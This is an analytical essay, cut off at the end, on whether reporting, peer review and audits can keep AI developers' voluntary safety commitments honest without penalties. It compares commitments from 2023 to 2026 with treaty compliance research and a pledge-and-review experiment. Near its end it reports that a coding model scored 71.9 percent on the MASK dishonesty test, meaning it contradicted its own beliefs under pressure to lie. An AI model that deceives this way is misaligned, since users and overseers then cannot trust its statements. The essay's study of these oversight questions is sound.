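# Can Reporting and Peer Review Keep AI Safety Commitments Honest Without Enforcement?

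## What AI developers have promised and who checks it

AI safety commitments are public promises by AI developers about how they will test, secure, release or pause their models. The first large set dates from July 2023, when seven American companies made promises at the White House. Four more major sets had followed by December 2026, in Seoul, Washington, Paris and London, and most of the largest developers also publish their own safety policies. Laws in California and the European Union now cover some of the same subjects, but all five sets are voluntary. A head of state who hosts the ceremony cannot use the promises to fine a company that breaks them.

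The problem of keeping promises honest without enforcement is older than AI. Governments have reported on their human rights records to committees of experts since the 1970s, and American nuclear plant operators have inspected one another since about 1980. In many such schemes, reviewers can ask questions, criticise and publish, but cannot punish. Whether that is enough to keep AI companies' promises honest depends on what "honest" means and exactly what they promised.

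### The terms

A *commitment* here means a public promise by an AI developer about how it will test, secure, release or pause its models. *Enforcement* means a penalty or order that an authority can impose for breaking a promise. If a restaurant's menu promises that no nuts enter the kitchen, a food inspector who can fine or close the restaurant can enforce that promise. An angry customer review doesn't count as enforcement, even though the bad publicity may well cost the owner more than a fine would. Counting it would settle by definition the question of how far publicity and scrutiny can work on their own.

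Without an inspector, there are still several ways to find out about the nuts. In a *self-report*, the restaurant reports on its own compliance, for example through a log of deliveries that the cook pins up by the door. In *expert committee review*, independent specialists examine the self-report, question the reporter and publish recommendations. A few allergists might read the log, question the cook and post their advice. In *peer review*, which is different from the refereeing of journal papers, other members of the same group do the examining. Here they would be the owners of the town's other restaurants, who know the tricks kitchens use and also know that they will be reviewed next. A *complaint procedure* lets a person or group allege a specific breach and get a reasoned finding. For example, a diner who came out in hives could send the receipt to an ombudsman, who hears both sides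 and writes a decision.

A *shadow report* is an alternative account that outsiders send to the reviewers. *Follow-up* is a later check on whether anyone acted on a recommendation or finding, and its result is published.

A *frontier AI developer* is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose models. A *safety framework* is a document in which the developer publishes which dangers it tests for and what it will do if a model shows them. Most frameworks contain *risk thresholds*, levels of dangerous capability or behaviour at which the developer must respond as the framework sets out. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gives an example from the version of Anthropic's framework then in force. The company had to strengthen its protections once a model could significantly help people with a basic technical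 background to make or obtain, and then use, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

### Three tests of an honest commitment

A commitment counts as honest if the reports on it are true, the developer keeps it, and the developer does not weaken it to avoid having to keep it.

A company might promise to test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons, and to hold back any model that crosses a set threshold. It fails the test of true reports if it says it tested a model before release when it had tested only an earlier, weaker version. If it skips the testing and openly admits it, it has reported truthfully but fails the test of promises kept. The test of promises not weakened covers a third case, in which the company raises the threshold when a new model is about to cross it. The company then passes the first two tests, because its reports are accurate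 and its conduct matches the text now in force, but the promise no longer restrains it.

Deciding whether a company changed a promise to escape it takes more judgement than checking whether its reports are true or its promises kept, because some changes are legitimate. All twelve of the policies that METR surveyed contain provisions for updating them, and a company that learns its threshold was in the wrong place should move it. Anyone who saved the old text can easily spot a change, but reviewers have to infer the motive from the timing and the reasons the company gives. True reports and kept promises are hard to check for a different reason. The standard is fairly plain, but the evidence (test logs, dates, internal messages) is inside the company.

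A developer that passes all three tests may have behaved just as well without joining the scheme. Crediting the scheme for that conduct would mistake a *selection effect* for an effect of the scheme. Passing also means very little when a promise is so vague that no conduct could break it. Both problems occur in the promises AI developers have made.

### The White House and Seoul, 2023 and 2024

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight commitments with the Biden administration. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Cohere, joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised to let people inside and outside the firm attack their models before release to find dangerous behaviour, a practice called red-teaming. They would guard the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone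 who has them run it. They would share information about risks with one another and with governments, invite outsiders to report flaws, develop ways of marking AI-made sound and images, and publish what their models could and could not do. They also made two broader promises, to research AI's risks to society and to apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

None of the promises had a deadline, and several covered only models more powerful than those already on the market. No company had to file a report, and nobody was assigned to check whether the promises were kept, though outside researchers later scored the companies on their own initiative.

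The promises became more exact at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. By METR's count, four more have joined since. The first sixteen included the big American developers as well as Mistral AI of France, Samsung and Naver of South Korea, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu AI of China. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025, and to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds. The British government, a co-host of the Seoul summit, published the commitments online as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 21 May 2024 and last added organisations to the list on 7 February 2025,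 just before the Paris summit.

Outsiders could check much of the Seoul promise without inside access, because it was a promise to publish. By December 2025, some ten months after the agreed date, METR had found published policies from twelve companies, which leaves at least eight of the twenty signers without one. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve policies, conditions for halting deployment in nine and conditions for halting development in eight. Cohere's policy had none of the three. Thresholds and a readiness to stop were the core of the Seoul promise, so some signers fell short of it even though they published a policy. Several developers have also since rewritten their policies.

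The Seoul signers promised much less about checking. They agreed to be open about how they carried out the commitments, except where openness would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive information out of proportion to the public benefit. They also agreed to explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments and academics take part in assessing risks. METR found an accountability element in all twelve policies, but it defines that element as "intentions" to set up internal and external oversight. No official body has the task of comparing the frameworks with what companies do. METR does its survey voluntarily, and it has some stake in the result because it introduced the idea of such policies in 2023.

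### The Joint Commitment, September 2026

The next set of commitments followed a run of cybersecurity incidents involving AI, including a hack of the model-sharing company Hugging Face, over which OpenAI now faces a class action. Developers themselves had begun to call for a slower pace. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump met the heads of the leading companies at the White House, and he and six of them signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026) lists the company signers as Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed in 2023 and at Seoul, are not on its list.

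Each company promised four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. These cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and are also meant to keep models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team to make sure that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator, to assess the same controls from outside.
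4. An independent committee of the board of directors, to oversee the work and receive reports from the internal teams and the auditor.

This is a far more extensive system of checks than Washington or Seoul had offered before. But each company sets up these checks itself. It picks the auditor, whose independence therefore needs separate protection, and the reports go to its own board. Duball (2026) reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". He also told reporters that it was very hard for an outsider to get into models this complex, although the accord relies on outside auditors.

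The September text had no dates. The White House published them on the evening of 3 December 2026, the day the six companies met the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place. By the same date, it also "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet and review its compliance, according to the White House text quoted in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (The Jerusalem Post, 2026).

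A company whose board committee first meets in June will therefore have missed a target without breaking a promise. The auditor's deadline has a bigger flaw, because it covers only the hiring. As Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. There is also no deadline for publishing their findings. A company could sign a contract with an auditor on 30 December and meet the deadline before any audit has begun. The auditor may also be hired a month before there are minimum standards to audit against, and the board committee may review compliance before the auditor has any findings to report.

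Press accounts differ on how binding the deadlines are. LaCasse (2026), in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, relays a report by the news site Semafor and describes the deadlines as binding, but adds that nobody knows what will happen to a company that misses one. Stan calls the pledges voluntary. Nobody has named a penalty, so there is no enforcement as defined above.

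Reports from September name xAI as the sixth signer, while the White House statement of December names SpaceX. Both names refer to the same developer, because SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026. A reviewer would still want to know which company's board is meant to supply the independent committee, since SpaceX's board also has rockets and satellites to oversee.

### The Paris Call and the Dumfries House Principles

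President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. Published lists of the signers differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) has six governments, ten companies and four civil society groups on a list that remains open. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, omitting the Japanese developer Sakana AI. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI are on both lists. According to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury secretary took part in the talks.

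The developers who signed promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to build mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use. They also promised to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A developer that turned every evaluator away could defend itself under either phrase. All the signers agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format, which would help reviewers, but they set no date for doing so.

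Elsewhere the signers committed themselves to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise. The force of that commitment depends on standards and powers that each country must supply for itself. The signers also committed themselves to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems for serious incidents. On the details, however, they only "recognize the value" of strengthening existing reporting arrangements, so that they classify incidents alike and share news of them in time, and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. They set no deadline for any of this. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch version both name verification among the areas where results are urgent, but the Canadian version omits the word. A French safety group, CeSIA, told Stanciuc's outlet that the declaration lacks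 teeth.

The Dumfries House Principles, launched at Buckingham Palace on 4 December 2026, are looser still. They grew out of a meeting that King Charles III held in September at Dumfries House, his residence in Scotland, and confidential talks afterwards. *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), from the Ditchley Foundation, the British foundation that ran the talks, names Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon among the companies whose people contributed, but lists no signers. The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026), a Reuters story, says the principles were "developed with" the companies, while LaCasse, citing the BBC, calls the companies signatories. KBY Technologies' *Dumfries House Principles* (2026) relays a contrary report that no firm formally signed and that royal sources spoke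 of "voluntary support". The contrary report is more believable because Ditchley lists no signers, and it would be unwise to hold a company to the principles as if it had signed them.

The ten principles include that AI should be "safe, honest, and transparent by design", that prudence at the frontier is common sense, that power should be accountable, and that the benefits and burdens of AI should be shared fairly. Few of them are commitments in the sense defined above, because most do not specify how a developer will test, secure, release or pause a model. The notes beneath the headings are more concrete. Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026), drawing on Politico, describes one under which people should be able to appeal to a human being when AI plays a part in the most serious decisions about health, justice, education or security. This would let people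 challenge a decision, but not complain that a company has ignored the principles. No body checks whether companies follow them, and Ditchley states that the aim "is not to prescribe a regulatory system".

### Who has promised what

A reviewer has to begin by working out which promises a given developer has actually made, and the lists overlap only in part.

| Developer | White House 2023 | Seoul 2024 | Joint Commitment 2026 | Paris Call, by 10 Nov. 2026 | Dumfries House 2026 |
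|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed | Contributed |
| OpenAI | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed | Contributed |
| Google | Signed | Signed | Signed | No | Contributed |
| Nvidia | Joined later | Joined later | Signed | No | Contributed |
| Meta | Signed | Signed | Signed | No | Not named |
| Microsoft | Signed | Signed | No | Signed | Contributed |
| Amazon | Signed | Signed | No | No | Contributed |
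| xAI (SpaceX) | No | Signed | Signed | No | Not named |
| Mistral AI | No | Signed | No | Signed | Not named |

Only Anthropic and OpenAI appear in every column. Checking is even less complete than participation. Developers report on themselves, and under the Joint Commitment six of them will also hire an auditor. None of the five sets of commitments provides for peer review, a complaint procedure, or an expert committee that questions developers and publishes recommendations. The closest thing to a complaint procedure comes from Paris, where governments promised to offer whistleblowers confidential channels for raising concerns but did not promise to issue reasoned findings.

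Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR, in remarks quoted by Duball, that he sees no way to reduce the risks except through legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers. He may be right about what governments should do, but companies are already making promises and will go on making them, and somebody has to judge those promises in the meantime. That person needs to know which of the three tests can be met through reporting, review and complaints when nobody can impose a penalty.

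## How review without penalties could work, and when it should fail

Suppose a developer skips a biological weapons test that it promised to run on every new model, and nobody can fine it. A review can still make the developer regret skipping the test, but only if five things happen in order. The breach must leave evidence, a reviewer must find it, people outside the company must learn of the breach, they must care, and their reaction must hurt the company more than running the test would have.

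Small losses at each step compound. If four in five breaches leave a trace, reviewers find four in five of those traces, and four in five of their findings are reported, the audience hears of only about half the breaches (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51).

### From breach to cost

Anyone can see that a promised safety framework is missing, but a skipped test leaves at most a gap in an internal log. With oil tankers, compliance depended heavily on what the rule covered. From 1954 to 1978, governments limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, where nobody was watching, and tankers discharged many times the legal limit. Governments then required separate tanks for ballast water, which inspectors could check in port, and nearly every owner complied. But Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, point out that ports could also detain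 a ship that lacked the right certificate, at a cost of about $20,000 a day. The tanker case therefore cannot show whether owners would have complied with an easily checked rule if there had been no penalty.

Companies that keep their commitments also need to leave traces that outsiders can check. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) describes how the Reagan administration tested parts for a space-based missile defence while a treaty with the Soviet Union restricted such tests. A legal unit in the Pentagon approved each test, usually because the device was too weak to work as a real component. Outsiders could not necessarily see that weakness, and the unit's rules were secret, so the Soviet Union had no way to tell whether the United States was keeping its promise, though it may well have been.

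Reviewers need access, skill and time to find traces of a violation, and many have little access. The political scientist Xinyuan Dai contrasts the nuclear non-proliferation regime, which sends inspectors, with most human rights bodies, which do not. Even governments with navies and spies miss a lot. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s capped the size of warships, but Japan built a cruiser a fifth heavier than it had announced, and according to one historian, the United States missed most of Japan's violations.

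The findings must then reach people outside the company, which won't happen if the reviewer delivers them in confidence. Under the Joint Commitment, even an excellent audit's findings could go no further than the company's own board.

An audience that learns of a breach may do nothing. American officials knew of or suspected some Japanese violations, but domestic politics kept them from responding effectively. For an AI developer, the audience might be customers, staff, investors or legislators, most of whom cannot judge a safety test. In *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, Lenox (2003) found that outsiders could not tell clean chemical companies from dirty ones, so they blamed whichever company was large and visible, or the whole industry. After an accident at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, other chemical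 companies' shares fell as well. If the public reacts to one AI developer's breach by distrusting all "the AI companies", some of the damage falls on its more careful rivals.

Finally, the reaction has to be severe enough. A week of bad press does little harm to a company whose customers have no better alternative. Lenox considers the threat of future regulation the most obvious pressure on firms. Regulation could hurt a developer far more than a boycott, though it too falls on the whole industry. A firm can also escape punishment under a voluntary scheme by leaving the scheme.

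Reporting can change conduct even when nobody exposes a breach. Creamer and Simmons (2019), in *The Proof Is in the Process*, set out four ways in which reporting to human rights bodies may improve a government's conduct. Officials absorb the standards they must report on, the government learns how to meet them, domestic groups use the process to press their demands, and the reviews help to develop the law. Similarly, a developer's staff might discover while writing a report that nobody is responsible for biological testing, and fix that. These effects make the promise easier to keep or change what people inside the company want, and they do not depend on public anger.

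### Keep, break or rewrite

A developer that cares only about its own losses will choose whichever of three options has the smallest expected loss. It can keep the promise and lose G. It can break the promise and lose C if the breach comes out, which has probability p, so the expected loss is p × C. Or it can rewrite the promise to allow the planned conduct and lose A, which covers the work, the public criticism and perhaps a few resignations. The probability p depends on whether the breach leaves a trace, whether a reviewer finds it and whether the news gets out. The loss C depends on how much the audience cares and what it can do in response.

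The figures below are invented. They could stand for millions of dollars.

| Situation | Keep (G) | Break (p × C) | Rewrite (A) | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak detection, easy rewriting | 200 | 0.3 × 300 = 90 | 50 | Rewrite |
| Strong detection, easy rewriting | 200 | 0.8 × 300 = 240 | 50 | Rewrite |
| Weak detection, costly rewriting | 200 | 0.3 × 300 = 90 | 250 | Break |
| Strong detection, costly rewriting | 200 | 0.8 × 300 = 240 | 250 | Keep |
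| Strong detection, costly rewriting, expensive promise | 2,000 | 0.8 × 300 = 240 | 250 | Break |

The developer keeps its promise only when the cost of keeping it (G) is smaller than both the expected loss from breaking it (p × C) and the cost of rewriting it (A). When rewriting costs 50, raising the chance of exposure from 0.3 to 0.8 changes nothing, because the developer would rewrite the promise rather than break it. If rewriting costs 250 and the chance of exposure is 0.8, the developer keeps its promise. When keeping the promise costs 2,000, the developer would not keep it even if exposure were certain, because it can lose at most 300 by breaking it.

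Better detection can also make a developer's record look better than its conduct. Suppose the developer loses 150 by rewriting its promise, and G stays at 200. With weak detection, it breaks the promise, because it loses only 90 by doing so. With strong detection, it would lose 240 by breaking the promise, so it rewrites it instead. A reviewer who counted only breaches would report that they had fallen to zero, although the developer does no more testing than before. The reviewer has to watch the text of the promise as closely as the conduct, and has to make unjustified changes embarrassing without discouraging justified ones.

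Real companies are more complicated than this model. They have to guess at p, they worry that a breach would make their later promises less credible, and some of their people would keep their word even at a loss. In the model, every breach is a choice, but treaty scholars have argued for decades about how often real breaches are deliberate.

### Two schools on why states keep treaties

The lawyers Chayes and Chayes argue that states seldom break treaties on purpose. Governments spend years shaping a treaty to their own interests before they sign it. Afterwards their officials mostly follow the rule, because they feel bound by it and because weighing the costs and benefits each time takes effort. When a state seems to breach a treaty, the text is often unclear, or the state lacks the means to comply, or the change it promised takes time. For example, a government that promises to cut sulphur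 dioxide may be unable to get power stations and drivers to change their behaviour. Punishment would achieve little in such a case, so it is better to clarify the rule, offer help and ask for more information.

This argument has some force for AI developers, even though they have plenty of money. Nobody knows exactly how to measure some of the dangers that developers have promised to keep below a threshold. Anthropic admits in its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. A developer could break such a promise through honest confusion, and if reviewers treated every miss as cheating, developers would soon stop answering their questions.

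Chayes and Chayes adopt as a working assumption that states tend to comply with treaties. They say that no one can verify the general level of compliance, and that they make the assumption because it is useful. They also acknowledge an exception, in which a state signs a human rights treaty to appease an audience and has little intention of carrying it out. A company that signs a safety pledge beside a president could be doing much the same.

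Downs and colleagues accept that states mostly comply, but doubt that we can learn much from this. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether orchestras need rehearsals. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals by 75 percent, and fifteen in a neighbouring district that has cut nothing. Both orchestras make few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. She overlooks the possibility that her own orchestra may have switched to easier music. States likewise avoid writing treaties that they expect people to break. On this view, the important thing is a treaty's *depth*, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done anyway.

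The Cold War treaty SALT II was easy for the United States and the Soviet Union to comply with. It limited missile launchers but left room for the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent, which fitted both sides' existing plans. To show why deeper treaties are harder to sustain, Downs and colleagues model two countries that each start with tariffs of 100 percent. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent holds if a country that cheats faces two periods of retaliation. Deeper cuts need longer retaliation because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. In their example, even permanent retaliation cannot support a cut of more than about 37 percent.

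They use "enforcement" broadly, to include retaliation by other states even when no authority orders it. In terms of the three-option model, they are saying that p × C must rise with G. Customers or rivals might impose that loss, so the argument does not rule out review without an authority. But it implies that a reaction just big enough to secure undemanding promises will fail to secure demanding ones.

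Both sides' arguments have weaknesses. Downs and colleagues acknowledge that the arms treaties at the end of the Cold War made deep cuts without enforcement provisions, though they reply that the Soviet system that would have built the weapons was disappearing anyway. They also grant that changes in technology, prices and ideas have done more for cooperation than dispute settlement and enforcement combined. Chayes and Chayes can answer the charge of shallowness by saying that a loose first agreement may lead to more serious attention to a problem. That is plausible for AI, where the promises made in Seoul were firmer than those made in Washington ten months earlier, but a company with no serious intentions would make the same argument.

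A high overall rate of compliance is consistent with both theories. Downs and colleagues suggest tracking a single field as its rules tighten to see whether punishments must also increase. They find that this happened in world trade, where deeper agreements came with more automatic retaliation. For AI, someone could rank the promises by cost and clarity before checking who had kept them. If breaches cluster among the vague promises and stop once reviewers clarify the text or help companies comply, Chayes and Chayes are right about this industry. If rich companies keep breaking clear promises whenever they are expensive to keep, Chayes and Chayes are wrong about it. Even full compliance may not solve the underlying problem. Chayes and Chayes recall that members of the whaling convention kept fully to their quotas while the whale population crashed, because the quotas were too high.

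### The selection effect

Depth concerns which promises people make, but it also matters who makes them. In a hypothetical group of twenty developers, ten are careful and would test every model whether or not they had promised to, and ten are careless and would test none. If eight careful developers and two careless ones join a review scheme that has no effect on anyone's behaviour, 80 percent of members will test their models, compared with 20 percent of non-members. A newspaper could report this 60-point gap as favouring the scheme, even though it is due entirely to who joined.

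Comparing members with outsiders can also make a scheme that worked look harmful. Suppose two careful and eight careless developers join, perhaps because the careless ones need the good publicity more, and the scheme persuades three of the careless ones to start testing. Half the members now test, up from a fifth, but they still compare badly with the developers outside, 80 percent of whom test. This is a realistic worry, since Lenox reports that the dirtier firms tended to join the American chemical industry's voluntary programme.

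Political scientists have debated this problem using data on members of the International Monetary Fund that promised not to restrict payments for trade. In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, von Stein (2005) re-examined earlier research on these members and asked whether the promise constrained governments or merely identified those already inclined to comply. Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The constraining power of international treaties*, replied that a treaty can do both, so evidence that it screens governments in this way does not show that it fails to constrain them. They also matched governments on their circumstances before estimating the effect, and still found a substantial one, close to the size that the earlier research had reported.

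Whether review without penalties works seems to depend on the promise. The political scientist Yonatan Lupu reports in *Guest Post by Yon Lupu* that the UN convention on women's rights appears to have brought significant improvements, whereas the covenant on civil and political rights and the convention against torture had no significant effect on violence such as torture and killings. This may be partly because a government can hide a beating in a cell more easily than a law that bars women from a job. There are only a few dozen frontier AI developers at most, so matching those that join an agreement with similar ones that don't will be much harder than it is for states. The best substitute is probably to record what each company did before it joined.

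### Pledge and review in the laboratory

An experimenter can avoid the selection problem by deciding who gets reviewed. Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations*, did this with 195 students in Magdeburg, Germany. They tested an idea behind the 2015 Paris climate agreement, in which countries choose their own pledges and then face review. The students played in groups of five, and the instructions did not mention the climate.

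Each of the five players received five black chips worth €0.10 each and fifteen red chips worth €1 each, and could keep them or give them to a common effort. Every chip given paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group gave 50 or fewer of its 100 chips, each player lost €20. Above 50, the risk of that loss fell steadily, reaching zero at 100. Once a group had passed 50, giving another red chip cost its owner €1 and returned about €0.45 to that player on average, with €0.05 paid directly and €0.40 coming from a two-percentage-point cut in the risk of losing €20. The same chip returned €2.25 to the group as a whole. Each player therefore did best by holding back, even though everyone would do best if all gave everything.

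Players first proposed a group target, and the median proposal became the target. Each player then announced a pledge and gave chips in two rounds. Targets and pledges were not binding, but everyone saw all the figures. About a quarter of the groups played without review. In the others, players graded one another from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient), the scale used in German schools, and saw the average grades. Some groups graded after the pledges, some between the two rounds of giving, and some at the end. The grades did not affect anyone's payout.

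Review changed players' proposals and pledges more than their giving. When grading came after the pledges or at the end, players proposed targets about 13 chips higher than the 79 proposed without review. Pledges rose too, though the evidence for that was weaker. Giving hardly changed when grading came after the pledges or halfway through. When it came at the end, groups gave 19 percent more, or about 69 chips instead of 58. That increase would cut the risk of the big loss from 84 to 62 percent, but it was only borderline statistically significant. Review had no direct effect on giving in any version. Any effect came through higher targets and pledges, which raised what players expected of one another.

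At the end of the game, graders gave worse marks to people who had pledged a lot, since those people often gave much less than they had promised. Everyone could see the broken pledges and the graders disapproved, but their reaction did not penalize the offenders. Results also varied widely. With grading at the end, one group gave 25 chips and another gave 95. Groups that gave 50 or fewer had an average of 1.66 free riders, defined as players who gave five chips or fewer in the first round. The most generous groups had almost none. When free riders held back, their more cooperative partners gave less in the second round.

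Review could have a larger effect on companies, which have customers and a reputation to lose, than on students playing once for pocket money. But the students had perfect information about one another, which no AI reviewer has. Barrett and Dannenberg found no sign that review did harm, and they recommend combining it with other measures. Anyone who graded AI developers on the ambition of their safety frameworks would still be measuring stated ambition, which changed most easily in the Magdeburg experiment.

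### What rivals do to the price of a promise

Free riders matter even more when the players compete. Suppose that delaying a model by six weeks costs a developer 200 in idle staff and computers if every rival delays too. If the rivals carry on, the developer might lose another 1,800 as customers, investors and researchers move to whoever is ahead. Keeping the promise would then cost 2,000, and in the table above, a developer breaks a promise that costs that much.

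Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described this kind of pressure when he announced a real delay in November 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that AI's risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes him as saying that Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He calls that very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Evidently a developer will sometimes accept a very substantial delay with no authority forcing it to. If Anthropic had signed a pledge a week earlier to delay training, though, a reviewer might easily have credited the pledge with a delay that the company wanted anyway.

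Anthropic does not promise to make that sacrifice every time. In the current version of its policy, which it has rewritten repeatedly, the company separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to unilaterally. It has also adopted "competitor-contingent commitments", which apply when it can be confident that other relevant developers are following the same recommendations. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

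There is a decent case for such conditions. In the example above, a promise to pause if rivals pause costs 200 to keep, so ordinary exposure could be enough to secure it. An unconditional promise costs 2,000 and will probably fail when it is most needed. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, concludes that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't follow in practice. GovAI also fears other developers will treat the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

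But a reviewer has to check "we will pause if they do" differently from "we will pause". The conditional promise requires evidence about the rivals' conduct as well as the promiser's, and it gives the promiser a new defence, that the others weren't really complying. Under Anthropic's wording, Anthropic itself has to be confident about its rivals, so a reviewer would need to know how it reached that judgement. Worse, if two developers each promise to pause only when the other does, both can race ahead for years while reporting truthfully and keeping their promises.

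The condition also has to be in the text from the start. In the essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the person who led Anthropic's rewrite says the company had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The writer concedes that readers could easily take the old policy as a promise to pause alone, and accepts that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. In the LessWrong discussion of the essay, one commenter quoted an earlier description of such commitments, under which a developer would delay its AI if needed, and thought it would be odd if that had silently meant "unless other groups" went ahead. A reviewer could not have determined from that description whether the exception applied.

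Including only some of the rivals in the scheme doesn't help much either. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably need international coordination. If he is right, six American companies could verify one another's conduct perfectly and still be unwilling to keep their promise to slow down, because they would lose their lead to China.

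## Writing commitments that can be checked

Reviewers can hold a company only to what it wrote. In four recent disputes, critics and companies largely agreed on what had happened and mostly argued about whether a promise applied to it. Better drafting could have settled that in advance.

### The five parts

A promise is checkable if it has a named act, a measurable trigger, a deadline, a responsible person and a record that an outsider can inspect. "We take nut allergies very seriously" has none of these. A restaurant could instead promise that whenever a supplier delivers food containing nuts, the head chef will send it back before the next meal and pin the signed return slip by the door. A diner who sees walnuts arrive at noon and finds no slip at dinner can then tell, without entering the kitchen, that the restaurant broke its promise.

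Each missing part gives the company an excuse. Without a deadline, it can always say it is about to act. Without a named person, the reviewer has nobody to question. Without a record, the company may keep its word but be unable to prove it. Triggers cause the most trouble because companies tend to define them by their own opinions. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Stopping is clear enough, but outsiders cannot observe the change of belief that would trigger it.

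### Rewriting a vague promise

In its Risk Management Framework of August 2025, xAI (2025) listed several kinds of information that it "may publish". One entry was to share "leading benchmark results" with "relevant audiences" upon "new major releases". Because the framework says "may", xAI could publish nothing on the list without breaking its commitment.

Changing "may publish" to "will publish" commits the company to publishing, but it could still count a single investor as the relevant audience. The text should therefore say that the results will go on the company's website. It should also promise results for every benchmark the framework names, because "leading" results could mean only the flattering ones.

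It is harder to specify which releases trigger testing. If the commitment covers only "major" releases, somebody has to decide which ones count, and a company in a hurry can skip testing by deciding that a release isn't major. A safer commitment covers every new or updated model that customers can use. It can still allow the company to rely on old scores after a trivial update, provided the company publishes its reasons.

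"Upon" a release is also too loose for a deadline. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, point out that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which a developer reports a model's test results. xAI did publish a card later, and could argue that this was soon enough. With a named signer and a test log added, the promise might read:

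> Before customers can use a new or updated model, xAI will publish on its website the model's score on every benchmark named in this framework. The head of safety will sign the results. xAI will keep the test logs for five years, including the exact versions of the model and the questions, and show them to the reviewer on request. If xAI relies on an earlier model's scores, it will publish its reasons by the same deadline.

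A reviewer could check most of this without visiting xAI. But the new text doesn't require good scores, so xAI could comply fully and still release a dangerous model.

### Four disputes over wording

xAI did set a firm limit elsewhere in the same framework. Its criterion for deploying a system was "maintaining a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK". MASK is a test that compares what a model says when asked neutrally with what it says under pressure to lie. The score is the share of questions on which the model holds a consistent belief and then contradicts it.

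xAI dated the framework 20 August 2025. Six days later it published the *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), for a coding model that had scored 71.9 percent. xAI's explanation was that it intended the model for coding and did not expect people to use it widely as a general assistant, so the result did "not currently pose serious concerns". In the same card, xAI acknowledged that customers could use the model for general chat, and gave that as its reason for running most of the tests it had run on Grok 4.

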